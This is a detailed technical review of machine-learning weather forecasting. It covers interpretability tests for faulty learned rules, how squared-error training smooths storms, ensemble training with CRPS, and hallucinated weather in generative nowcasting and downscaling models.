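In the last experiment, Hakim and Masanam added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic. Those shallower than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while deeper ones grew quickly into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour, a storm that had previously intensified decayed instead.

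This is better evidence than a forecast score that the model learned sound rules, because the smooth average atmosphere resembles no single day in the training data, so the model could hardly have copied the responses from memory. But Hakim and Masanam compared the results with published theory and observations, and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. They found agreement in the pattern, and could have missed a response that was 30% too strong. The dry hurricane is the weakest of the results. A network that had learned only that hurricanes don't occur in dry air would also let the storm die, without representing the heat that condensing vapour releases. Passing a test is also evidence only about the disturbance that was tested.

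### Maps of what raised the prediction

The tests so far don't look inside the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the approaches that do into methods that explain a model after it has been trained and models that people can understand from the start. The best-known product of the first approach is the attribution map, which colours each pixel of an input image by how much it raised or lowered the prediction.

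Such maps have revealed real faults, including the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag. Mitchell and colleagues describe a more reassuring case, in which Hilburn and colleagues (2021) used the maps on GREMLIN, a network that estimates radar echoes from satellite images. The maps pointed to four main strategies for strong echoes, all of which seemed meaningful. But each map covers a single case and somebody has to interpret it, so people may never notice a rule that the model uses only in rare weather.

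The methods can also disagree about the same network, partly because a pixel's contribution depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a model multiplies the temperature at a pixel by 2, and that temperature is 15 °C. The pixel's contribution is +30 against a baseline of 0 °C, +2 against a seasonal average of 14 °C, and −10 against 20 °C, so the same pixel can be red on one map and blue on another. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff published a study in 2022 on how faithful such explanations are, and another in 2023 on the choice of baseline in geoscience. In 2024, Bommer and colleagues published a guide to evaluating and ranking the methods for climate science.

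Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would alert someone who doesn't already suspect a fault. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight background blur) to every image of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as clean if the share stayed below 10%.

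When the image contained the tag, four kinds of attribution map highlighted it in both faulty and clean networks. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map with only the tag marked, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. With the simplest method on the dog photographs, the maps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the clean one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

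They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some participants had received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation provided | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
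|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on something the user has defined in advance, so the user has to think of the tag before testing for it. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3, so people hesitated but didn't reject it. The influential training images made them equally hesitant about the clean model.

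The tests used X-rays and images of dogs, and Adebayo and colleagues don't claim the result carries over to other kinds of data. Faulty strategies may well be harder to notice in weather models, because a misleading signal in climate data often has no outline. The global CO2 concentration in the ACE2 emulators, for example, is more like the blur than the tag.

### Models that people can read

Mitchell and colleagues argue for avoiding the problem by building models simple enough to inspect completely. Their example detects overshooting tops, the bubbling domes that form where a strong updraft pushes above the flat top of a thunderstorm, often a sign of severe weather. They used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a few learned curves:

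score = constant + f₁(brightness) + f₂(texture) + f₃(temperature) + three functions of pairs

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each function is a lookup table that anyone can plot. The model detects a top wherever the probability is at least 0.5. Its three inputs are based on what a human analyst looks for in a satellite image, which is a bright, bumpy patch colder than its surroundings. The texture input counts only where the cloud is colder than 250 K.

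When the team plotted the brightness curve, they found an odd spike at low values, which made some dark pixels count as evidence of a storm. They first attributed the spike to the shadows of overshooting tops, but on closer inspection they found that it came from small low clouds and other dark areas. They flattened it by hand, without retraining. They also raised the weight of strong texture and lowered that of weak texture. A neural network offers no comparable way to correct a single rule.

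The edits raised the share of labelled pixels that the model found from 7.0% to 14.4%, while the share of its detections that were correct fell from 51.9% to 48.7%. Both figures are hard to interpret because the team had no labels for overshooting tops and used radar-based labels for convection, which covers a much larger area. If 30 of 100 convective pixels were tops, a perfect detector of tops would score 30 hits and 70 misses. The edited model detected more than twice as many pixels as before (63,179 against 28,850). Lowering the probability threshold would also have increased the detections, and the published scores don't separate that effect from the benefit of better rules.

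Mitchell and colleagues concede that the model is less accurate than more complex ones, but they did not compare them directly, so the size of the difference is unknown. The model mistakes other cold, rough cloud features for overshooting tops. Because the researchers could inspect every curve, they could attribute these errors to the limits of a simple model with three inputs and not to a faulty rule. However, they had no physical explanation for the function that combines texture and temperature, and regard it as a correction to the other curves.

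The larger obstacle is that this approach works with a handful of inputs that an expert has prepared, while GraphCast takes in hundreds of millions of numbers.

### Inside GraphCast

For models of that size, researchers have begun to borrow a tool from the study of language models. At each of 40,962 points on its internal mesh, GraphCast represents the weather as 512 numbers, none of which means much alone. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features:

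internal state ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

The d's are 4,096 learned patterns, and the z's are their strengths, at most 32 of which can be nonzero at any point. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found one feature that follows tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it scored 0.48 on a scale that penalises misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best single number among the 512 scored 0.01. Two other features follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast never receives as an input. They point out that this is only a correlation. An untrained GraphCast with random values also yields features with daily and seasonal cycles.

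The cyclone feature might have responded to any strongly rotating air, so the researchers tested it further by changing its strength inside the network. Amplifying it made the predicted storm stronger and damping it made the storm weaker, and the altered forecasts passed their checks on conservation and the balance of forces. This shows that GraphCast uses the feature, which no attribution map could have established.

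The search also showed that some features respond to the layout of GraphCast's own mesh, where only some points have long-range connections, often regardless of the weather. Nobody had planted this pattern. The main advantage of an autoencoder over the concept scores is that researchers don't have to list in advance what to look for.

The results of a sparse autoencoder depend partly on chance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, differing only in their random starting values, and compared them over 205 cyclones. The best cyclone feature differed from one autoencoder to the next, and its typical overlap with the storms ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The broader arrangement recurred, with several features sharing the information about a storm's position and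 pressure. A faulty rule could be spread over several features in the same way, so an analyst who looked at only one feature of one autoencoder might miss it. The method also assumes that simple sums can separate the features. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) tries to relax this assumption by giving each feature its own learned response curve.

### What it takes to rule a faulty strategy out

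A test can rule out a faulty rule only if that rule and the sound one would give different results and somebody knows which is right. Validation on distant regions meets both conditions when the suspected rule relies on proximity. If the biomass model had kept its R² of 0.5 at 100 km, proximity could not have explained its skill. A response test with a physics-based twin also meets both conditions, but only within the range of the experiment and as far as the twin is correct. Without a twin, as with Pangu-Weather, the test can rule out gross violations of physics but not moderate errors. Reading every curve of a small model can rule out any rule the model doesn't contain, but it can't reveal wrong labels.

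Importance scores, partial dependence plots, attribution maps and internal features can only suggest a faulty strategy, because none of them includes an independent right answer. They should be used to identify possible faults for stricter tests to check. No combination of tests can yet show that a global forecasting model is free of faulty strategies, since each stricter test rules out only the strategies that somebody thought to check. The mesh features in GraphCast are still only suspected of reflecting a faulty strategy, and MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether they harm the forecasts.

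## Why can a forecast with a low error still be physically wrong?

A learned model can follow sound rules and still predict weather that could not occur. The cause is often the error measure used in training, which gives the best score to a blend of the possible outcomes. A blend of several possible storms may not resemble any real storm.

### How squared error leads to an average

Two states of the atmosphere can look the same on a model's grid and develop differently, because the differences between them are too small for the grid or the observations to capture. The training data therefore contain cases that a network can't tell apart but that have different sequels, and it has to give all of them the same answer. If that answer is c and the sequels are values of x, the expected squared error is

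E[(x − c)²] = variance of x + (mean of x − c)²

The network cannot change the first term. The second is zero only when c equals the mean, so training moves the prediction towards the average of the possible futures.

The average of the possible futures is smoother than any one of them. Suppose a cold front is equally likely to arrive at any time between noon and 6 p.m., and will lower the temperature by 30 °C the moment it arrives. The drop is sudden in every possible future, but the average falls steadily by 5 °C an hour. Similarly, on a map, a large low-pressure system that lies in nearly the same place in every future survives the averaging, while rain bands and gusts that lie in different places largely cancel out. Small features become unpredictable first, so they should fade first, and the fading should get worse with lead time.

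### The double penalty

Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall in either cell A or cell B, with equal chance, and the other cell will stay dry. A forecaster who picks one cell is exactly right half the time. The other half, the forecast is wrong by 10 mm in both cells, because it misses the rain in one and wrongly predicts rain in the other. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The squared error is then 100 per cell, so the expected squared error is 50, the same as for a forecast of no rain in either cell. A forecast of 5 mm in both cells is always wrong by 5 mm, which gives a squared error of only 25, but it never predicts the heavy rain that falls in one of them.

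Training on absolute error instead, as Huawei did with Pangu-Weather, doesn't remove the problem. The forecast that minimises this error is the median of the possible outcomes rather than their mean. If rain is certain to fall in just one of three equally likely cells, each cell is more likely to be dry than wet, so the forecast with the lowest expected error has no rain anywhere.

The 5 mm forecast is correct on average, but it is too low where the rain falls and too high where it doesn't. Anyone who checks only the wet cell will therefore always find it too low. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average will look too weak in studies that select events because they turned out to be extreme. Case studies of famous storms have this bias.

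Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, work out how much a forecast can gain just by being timid. Let T be the typical size of the real departures from normal weather, F the size of the predicted ones, and r the correlation between the two. Then

error² = F² + T² − 2rFT

For a given r, the error is lowest when F = rT, so the less certain a forecast is, the more it must be shrunk to minimize the error. The error combines an information error, |T − rF|, which measures the missing signal, and a noise error, F√(1 − r²), which measures predicted features unrelated to what happened. Their squares add up to error². The table shows the effect for T = 1 and r = 0.6, roughly the correlation of ECMWF's single physics-based forecast at ten days.

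| Forecast | F | Total error | Information error | Noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic variability | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Same forecast, shrunk by 40% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Shrinking lowers the total error by about 11% without adding any knowledge of the weather.

When they applied the split to a year of GraphCast forecasts, GraphCast kept its advantage over ECMWF's physics-based model for the height of the 500 hPa surface, where it amounted to about 12 hours of extra lead time. For temperature, wind and pressure near the surface, the physics-based forecast had an equal or lower information error, so a good part of GraphCast's advantage there came from predicting less variable weather. However, exaggerating the forecast in the table until F = 1.67 would reduce the information error to zero, again without adding knowledge, so the information error means little without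 the noise error. Both researchers work at ECMWF and used its own analysis as the truth.

Smoothing can also lower the error of physics-based forecasts. In *Separating the signal from the noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2026), the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has a lower total error than its individual members but the same information error. It is therefore fairer to compare a smooth learned forecast with that average than with a single forecast. In an earlier comparison over six months of 2018–2019, Pangu-Weather did slightly better than ECMWF's single forecast between days three and ten, but clearly worse than the ensemble average.

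### Missing energy and weak vertical motion

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) was one of the first studies to check a learned global model for physical realism. It compared energy spectra, which show how much energy a weather map contains in waves of each length. Pangu-Weather's forecasts had less energy than ERA5 at wavelengths shorter than about 500 to 700 km, although the model's grid points are only 28 km apart. Most of the loss occurred in the first 24 hours. The spectra of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts hardly changed with lead time.

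Averaging over possible futures explains only part of this. At 12 to 24 hours, the average of ECMWF's ensemble still had nearly all of ERA5's fine-scale energy, while Pangu-Weather had already lost much of it. At five days, Pangu-Weather had more energy in the large weather systems than the ensemble average did. Its forecasts were therefore not a true average, because they lost small-scale detail too early and smoothed the large scales too little. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) gives a similar hint about GraphCast. It turns a deterministic model into an ensemble by randomly altering the model's adjustable values. At ten days, the altered forecasts were individually 13% worse than the original, but their average was 16% better. Averaging would have helped much less if the original forecast had already been the average of the possible futures. GraphCast was trained on chains of forecasts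 covering up to three days, which probably left its ten-day forecasts only partly averaged.

Bonavita also compared the wind with the pressure. Well above the ground and away from the equator, the force from pressure differences nearly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation, and the wind blows along the height contours at a speed of

geostrophic wind = g × slope of the pressure surface / f

where g is gravity and f depends on latitude. The small remainder, the ageostrophic wind, crosses the contours. It makes air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain. In Pangu-Weather both parts were weaker than in ERA5, and the ageostrophic part had lost proportionally more, increasingly so with lead time. The vertical motion calculated from its winds over the sea was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts of the same nominal resolution. These averages cover only a few days of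 September 2023.

A smaller ageostrophic share means that the wind follows geostrophic balance too closely, not that wind and pressure become inconsistent with each other, as Bonavita concludes. Averaging several possible futures would have this effect. The equation above is linear, so the average of balanced futures is itself balanced, while rising air that occurs in a different place in each future cancels out. This would also reconcile his results with those of Hakim and Masanam, who found that Pangu-Weather's wind adjusts to a pressure disturbance much as theory requires, because a model can reproduce the balance and still lack the departures from it that make the weather.

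### Windstorm Poly

A later test on a finer grid found the opposite fault as well. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) studied Poly, a storm that struck the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. They compared Bris, a Norwegian learned model with a 2.5 km regional grid, to the physics-based model that runs on the same grid and supplied the analyses for the second stage of Bris's training.

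The AI model Bris had a lower error than the physics-based model for wind speed over the region, though usually not for pressure. Six hours ahead, it placed the storm's centre 17 km from the analysed position, compared with 14 km for the physics-based model. But its strongest wind was 23.5 metres per second, compared with 26.4 in the analysis and 26.1 in the physics-based forecast. Thirty hours ahead, it underestimated the gales south of the centre, which hit Amsterdam, by at least 10 metres per second.

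The researchers then calculated the geostrophic wind at places where the balance should nearly hold. Bris's winds departed from it much more than those in the physics-based forecast and the analysis did, and the departure grew with lead time. Most of the excess disappeared when they averaged each field over squares about 32 km wide, so its main source was fine-grained noise in the predicted fields.

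The geostrophic wind is calculated from the slope of the height field, so small errors in height can cause large errors in wind. At the latitude of the Netherlands, an error of 10 centimetres in the height difference between neighbouring grid points 2.5 km apart changes the wind by about 3.4 metres per second. On a 28 km grid, the same error changes it by only 0.3 metres per second. Ten centimetres would barely affect the average height error, but anything calculated from the slope will be wrong.

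Near the storm's centre, where the balance also depends on the curvature of the flow, Pasquini and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the heights before testing the balance, which removed the noise. Bris's wind there stayed within about 5 metres per second of the balanced value, while the physics-based forecast and the analysis departed from it by up to 15 metres per second, as expected in a moving, changing storm. Bris was therefore too balanced, like Pangu-Weather. Bris also produced the broad spiral of rising air but few of the small updrafts and downdrafts. The squared error may not be the only reason these were missing, because the developers had given vertical motion a low weight in training.

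All this evidence comes from one storm and from output saved every six hours, but the conflict between noise and smoothing also appears elsewhere. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) describes models that extend satellite images by a few hours. Training them over several steps at once would have reduced noise but increased smoothing, so the developers decided against it. The forecasts still lost detail at scales below about 100 km, and they lost more at three hours than at one.

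### Rivers of moisture and a sharp front

Smoothing matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air that can bring heavy rain when it reaches a coast. Detection programs flag places where the moisture flow exceeds a set value. Suppose that value is 250 units and a river of 400 units is equally likely to arrive at either of two places. The average forecast has 200 units at both, so the program detects no river.

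Swenson, Moore and Mahoney (2026), in *Atmospheric Rivers in Machine Learning Weather Models*, found that learned models represent atmospheric rivers well by some aggregate measures but make them slightly too weak and small. Messori and colleagues add that the rivers were too smooth, and that the same models beat physics-based ones on moisture flow at individual grid points. Among five learned models tested on the US West Coast, Aurora had low errors for individual variables but was the worst at detecting rivers. The river-detection programs may exaggerate the difference, since their designers tuned many of them to physics-based output and reanalyses.

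Forecasts of tornado conditions have a similar problem. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) examined four learned models over ten events. In forecasts made a week ahead, all four tended to miss the highest values of an index of thunderstorm potential and of a measure of how the wind turns with height. The shortfalls differed by model and quantity, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the error measure from other differences between the models.

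In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains and lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C within 12 hours. Messori and colleagues summarise a study by Schumacher and colleagues in which learned models, three to four days ahead, predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast. High-resolution physics-based forecasts produced a sharp front, though weaker than the real one, and a simulation with a 600-metre grid improved its structure but not its speed. The learned forecasts would have been more useful for deciding when to close a road, but less useful for judging how suddenly the cold would arrive.

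### Weak cyclones and coarse training data

Learned models predict the tracks of tropical cyclones very well but their strength poorly. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models matched the US global physics-based model on the track but, unlike that model, underestimated the storm's intensity (Sudler and colleagues, cited by Messori and colleagues). Bonavita gives the example of a forecast of Typhoon Doksuri made five and a half days ahead. Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa, and ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 957 hPa. The observed value was 944 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

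Averaging the possible outcomes can give a good forecast of a cyclone's track but make the cyclone too weak. If the possible positions scatter around a point, their average is close to that point. But averaging the pressure maps spreads the deep centres over a wide area and leaves a broad, shallow low.

The training data add to the problem because ERA5's grid is too coarse to properly capture a hurricane's strongest winds, which often form a ring only a few tens of kilometres across. A model that copied ERA5 perfectly would still produce hurricanes that are too weak, and a test against ERA5 would not reveal the error. Messori and colleagues note that the assessment of a model's cyclone intensity can reverse when the model is compared with best-track data, the records that agencies compile for each storm, instead of ERA5.

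Bonavita's comparison of vertical motions allows a rough estimate of how much the grid contributes. Pangu-Weather's were about 60% as strong as those of physics-based forecasts run at ERA5's resolution, and about half as strong as those of ECMWF's finer operational model, so the coarser physics-based forecasts must have reached about 83% of the finer model's strength. By this arithmetic, the coarse grid accounts for about a third of Pangu-Weather's shortfall, and its learning and smoothing account for the rest. The estimate is for average vertical motion over the oceans, and the grid's share could well be larger for hurricane winds. Bris learned from 2.5 km analyses and still underestimated Poly's wind, which gives some support to the view that finer data alone won't solve the problem. However, those analyses covered only 3.3 years and included few comparable storms.

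### Scoring a set of forecasts

A model does not have to average if its training rewards it for giving the whole range of outcomes. The usual score for this is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(z) is the predicted probability that the value will be z or less, and x is what happens, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

The term 1(x ≤ z) is 0 below the observed value and 1 from there upwards, so the score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from having known the answer. Lower is better. An equivalent form is easier to use with an ensemble:

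CRPS = average |member − x| − ½ × average |member − other member|

The first part is the members' error. The second rewards disagreement among them. Without that reward, the model would move all members to the middle instead of keeping several different futures.

In the two-cell example, suppose half the members forecast 10 mm in cell A and half forecast none. Whether cell A gets 10 mm or none, the members' average error is 5 mm. Two members picked at random differ by 10 mm half the time, so their average difference is also 5 mm. The score is the average error minus half the average difference, or 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 mm. A single forecast has no difference between members to subtract, so its score equals its error.

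| Forecast for the two cells | Expected CRPS per cell |
|---|---|
| 10 mm in one cell, picked at random | 5 mm |
| 5 mm in both | 5 mm |
| Half the members with rain in A, half with rain in B | 2.5 mm |

The CRPS is a proper score, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Real ensembles are small, so developers often use a "fair" version that corrects for the limited number of members. Google DeepMind trains its WeatherNext 2 ensemble on the fair CRPS. Diffusion models such as GenCast also aim to give the true probabilities, but they use a different training method.

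### What ensemble training restores

The clearest gain is sharpness. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that the individual members of its ensemble model, which was trained with a probabilistic score, are much sharper than the forecasts of older learned models and keep a plausible energy spectrum. At long lead times, a single member has a higher squared error than a blurry forecast, as expected from the double penalty, but it still had a lower error than a single member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Messori and colleagues also find that generative and ensemble models keep fine detail, and that this often changes which model performs best for rain and wind. They caution that many of the studies come from the models' own developers. The restored detail may still be in the wrong place or not correspond to real weather at all.

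Forecasters can easily lose the sharpness of an ensemble's individual forecasts by looking only at the ensemble mean, because averaging smooths them and makes storms look weak again. ERA5 also underestimates hurricane strength, and training an ensemble model on it can't correct that.

The CRPS also doesn't measure whether the parts of a forecast are consistent with each other, because it scores one value at a time. Suppose half the members of a second ensemble have 10 mm in both cells and the other half have none in either. In each cell, this ensemble has the same probabilities as the good one, so its CRPS is also 2.5 mm. But every member is impossible, because the rain falls in exactly one cell.

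An energy score can detect this. It has the same form as the CRPS but uses the distance between whole maps instead of the difference at one point. The good ensemble scores 3.5 mm and the impossible one 6.5 mm. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) compares several scores of this kind for training, but each covers one variable at a time, so none of them directly penalises a member that combines the deep low of one future with the light winds of another.

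A model may still learn to keep its variables consistent. Networks of this kind usually produce all the variables of a member together, and a diffusion model in principle learns their joint probabilities, but neither design guarantees consistency. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) tracked the balance between wind and pressure through 30-day forecasts from two versions of a learned model. Both roughly kept the balance, but departures from it fluctuated more in one version, so details of the training evidently matter. The Norwegian weather service has since trained versions of Bris on the CRPS. Pasquini and colleagues tested only the older, deterministic version, so their results don't show whether the new training removes the noise that upset the balance in Poly.

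## When does a generative model invent weather that is not there?

Developers turned to generative models largely to reduce the smoothing that training on squared error causes. Where the input doesn't determine the finer detail, a generative model fills it in from patterns in its training data, and it can produce a convincing storm that never existed.

### Two ways to produce detail

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns the input and random numbers into an image. The discriminator classifies images as real or generated, and training adjusts the generator so that more of its images pass as real. Blurred rain maps are easy to recognise as generated, so the generator learns to make sharp ones.

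Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, built a GAN for rain over the United Kingdom. From radar images of the past 20 minutes, it generates 18 more, covering the next 90 minutes. It has two discriminators, one that penalises blur in single images and one that penalises jumps in a sequence. Training raises the value of

D(images) + T(sequence) − 20 × |average of six samples − real radar|

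where D and T are the scores from the two discriminators, and the last term gives more weight to heavy rain. With D and T alone, the forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming that the rain stays where it is. The last term improves the positions. Because it applies to the average of six samples, it moves them as a group towards the right place and leaves each one free to be sharp.

A diffusion model learns from real weather maps to which developers have added random noise of varying strength. The network learns to remove the noise, which amounts to learning the direction in which a noisy map becomes more probable:

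score = gradient of log p(x)

To generate a map, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps, often 1,000, towards the map its network predicts. The network is trained with squared error, so its early predictions are a blurry average of the possible maps. But the random noise tips the result towards one of them, and near the end so little noise remains that only one map fits.

A perfectly trained model of either kind would draw each possible future as often as that future follows from such an input. Any one sample can therefore differ from the weather that occurs.

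Real diffusion models also draw some impossible samples. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a philosophical study of generative models in science, summarises an explanation by Aithal and colleagues. In the earlier example, 10 mm of rain falls in one of two cells. Late in the process, when about 1 mm of noise is left, the model should move the value for cell A towards 0 mm if it is just below 5 mm and towards 10 mm if it is just above, so the correct direction reverses within about half a millimetre. Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions, so the push away from 5 mm is too weak and some samples get stuck with 5 mm in both cells, which never happens.

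### What counts as a hallucination

Aithal and colleagues call a sample a hallucination if the training data contain almost no examples like it. In small test models, they removed 95% of such samples by discarding those whose predicted end result fluctuated unusually during denoising. Rathkopf objects that a rare sample may be a discovery. This matters for weather because such a filter could also discard a correct forecast of a record-breaking storm.

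In his own definition, a hallucination is an output that misrepresents the real phenomenon, given how people normally read outputs of that kind. The misrepresentation must be unintended and must come from the generating process, not from the training data or the input. The weak hurricanes that a model copies from ERA5 are therefore errors but not hallucinations.

The first condition applies differently to different products. People read an ensemble member as weather that could happen. If fifty members all differ, at most one can come true, but that doesn't make the others hallucinations. A member is a hallucination if it could not have happened, for example because it combines a hurricane's central pressure with light winds, even if each value is normal for the season. A member can also be impossible because it contradicts its input. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*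 (Legasa, Doury and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" for local weather that is incompatible with the large-scale weather supplied to the model.

Forecasters can check for impossible combinations of weather conditions before the event, for example by testing the balance between wind and pressure. They need many forecasts and their outcomes to check whether possible futures appear with the right probabilities.

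Rathkopf argues that some hallucinations are inevitable, because no training set is large enough to specify which of a model's astronomically many possible outputs could really occur. He also expects hallucinations to look right locally, since small-scale patterns recur often in the data and long-range relationships are harder to learn. But a weather service can't use his argument to estimate whether to expect one bad ensemble member in ten or one in a million.

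### Rain in the next 90 minutes

Ravuri and colleagues trained their GAN on UK radar data from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. They compared it with two other neural networks and with PySTEPS, a widely used method that moves the observed rain along and adds random variations. All three networks placed the rain more accurately than PySTEPS. But 90 minutes into the forecast, the other two networks showed only as much detail as radar data averaged over 32 km squares in one case and 16 km squares in the other. The GAN's rain varied at each scale about as much as the real rain did.

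The team then asked 56 forecasters at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, to rank forecasts by accuracy and value. Each ranked 20 cases of medium or heavy rain, with the methods unnamed and in random order. The GAN came first in 88% of the medium cases and 89% of the heavy ones. Some forecasters who preferred another method noted that heavy rain faded by 90 minutes in the GAN's forecasts and that it predicted isolated showers poorly.

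Realistic images might have impressed the forecasters regardless of accuracy. McGovern and colleagues report that, according to the study's supplement, the forecasters relied on their expertise and were not swayed by how realistic the images looked. The interviews offer some support for this, because forecasters criticised PySTEPS for misplaced and excessive rain even though its rain was as realistically varied as the GAN's.

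The 2022 catalogue nevertheless expresses doubt that the result holds generally, and the design of the ranking task is a good reason for that doubt. In each case, the forecasters saw what had actually happened next to the forecasts, so their rankings can't show whether a sharp but wrong image would mislead someone who doesn't yet know the outcome. Testing that would require withholding the outcome, asking participants whether to issue a warning, and including some sharp forecasts that were wrong.

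Two statistical checks find faults that people would miss by eye. The first, a rank histogram, counts how often the real value falls below, between or above the ensemble members. It showed that the GAN's members were too similar, more so than those of PySTEPS, so a forecaster who looked at several would underestimate the uncertainty. The second check applies the CRPS to areas instead of single cells. In the two-cell example, when the total over both cells is scored, the ensemble with rain in exactly one cell gets a perfect 0 mm and the impossible one with rain in both or neither gets 5 mm. Ravuri and colleagues found a similar fault in one of their comparison networks, which predicts probabilities for each cell separately. It did about as well as the GAN on single cells but clearly worse on larger areas.

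### Holes in the radar picture

Geiss and Hardin (2021), cited by McGovern and colleagues, used deep learning to fill gaps in radar coverage. People read a filled radar image as a picture of current weather, so it is an error for the model to add a storm just because one could plausibly be there.

Even a perfect generative model can invent most of the storms it draws. Suppose that a storm occupies a certain hole in 5% of rainy hours and that the surrounding echoes give no hint of it. A model that has learned the statistics exactly also draws a storm there in 5% of those hours, but at random. In 1,000 rainy hours there are then 50 real storms and 50 generated ones, and on average only 2.5 coincide. About 95% of the storms that a forecaster sees in the hole do not exist, although the images have the right number of storms of the right size.

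Outside a radar hole, a forecaster can compare a suspicious echo with a second radar, a rain gauge or a report from the public. A hole in mountains or thinly populated country may have none of these, so forecasters may be unable to rule out a false storm until it should have reached an area with coverage. A storm moving at 30 km/h needs more than three hours to cross a hole 100 km wide. McGovern and colleagues warn that many hours can pass before anyone has the data to discredit a false feature. They add that subtle errors are the most troublesome because forecasters are less likely to catch them, but they don't report how often this happens.

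Developers can measure the error by hiding part of the image where the radar works, having the model fill it, and comparing the result with the hidden data. They should count invented and missed storms separately, because an average squared error would favour a blurry fill. The hidden patches should also match real holes in size and terrain, or the test will be too easy. In live use, generating a hundred fills instead of one would show how likely a storm is. In the example above, about five would contain a storm, which matches the 5% risk. Estimating the echoes from satellite images, as GREMLIN does, is safer in principle because the satellite observes the area the radar misses.

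### Local rain from a coarse climate model

Downscaling also fills in missing detail, but usually for a whole region at once. Legasa and colleagues trained four emulators of a regional climate model that covers France and north-eastern Spain on a 12.5 km grid. They gave the emulators the regional model's own winds, temperature, humidity and pressure, averaged to a grid of about 150 km, so that a mismatch between two models could not affect the result. They trained the emulators on simulated weather for 1951–2100 with high future emissions, and tested them on 2005–2100 under a moderate emissions scenario.

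| Emulator | What it produces for a day | Adjustable values | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asym | A single rain map | 0.4 million | 3.50 mm |
| B-Gamma | Rain probabilities for each grid point separately | 0.4 million | 3.48 mm |
| ParamDiffusion | Rain maps based on B-Gamma's probabilities | 16 million, plus B-Gamma | 3.29 mm |
| CPMGEM | Rain maps based directly on the large-scale weather | 63 million | 3.18 mm |

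The last two are diffusion models, and their errors in the table are for the average of 50 maps. Both reproduced the long-term statistics very well, including the fine-scale variability and the extremes of local rain. For rain averaged over the region, they were at most 1 mm too low even on the wettest few percent of days. B-Gamma gives realistic probabilities at each point, but a map drawn from them is a scatter of unconnected pixels, because each point's rain is drawn independently of its neighbours'.

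The team then picked eight days, several of them extreme, and drew 1,000 maps for each. They averaged the rain over blocks of three by three grid points and checked whether the regional model's value at each place lay between the lowest and highest of the 1,000 values. On moderate days it mostly did. On the day with the highest rainfall at any single grid point, the regional model's rain exceeded the highest value by up to 54.9 mm for CPMGEM and 50.6 mm for ParamDiffusion. Asym's single map was wrong by up to 148.7 mm. This comparison favours the diffusion models, because their error is measured from the closest of 1,000 values at each place.

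Some misses of this kind would happen even with perfect probabilities. At any one grid point, the true value should exceed all 1,000 draws about once in 1,001 days, or some 35 times in the 96-year test period, and the team had picked this day because it was extreme. But B-Gamma used the same inputs, and its probabilities covered the true values at individual grid points better than those of either diffusion model, so the inputs were compatible with heavier rain. ParamDiffusion starts from B-Gamma's probabilities, so it seems to have lost part of the extreme rain while making the maps coherent. Counting the misses over all days would show how much of the failure is due to choosing an extreme day.

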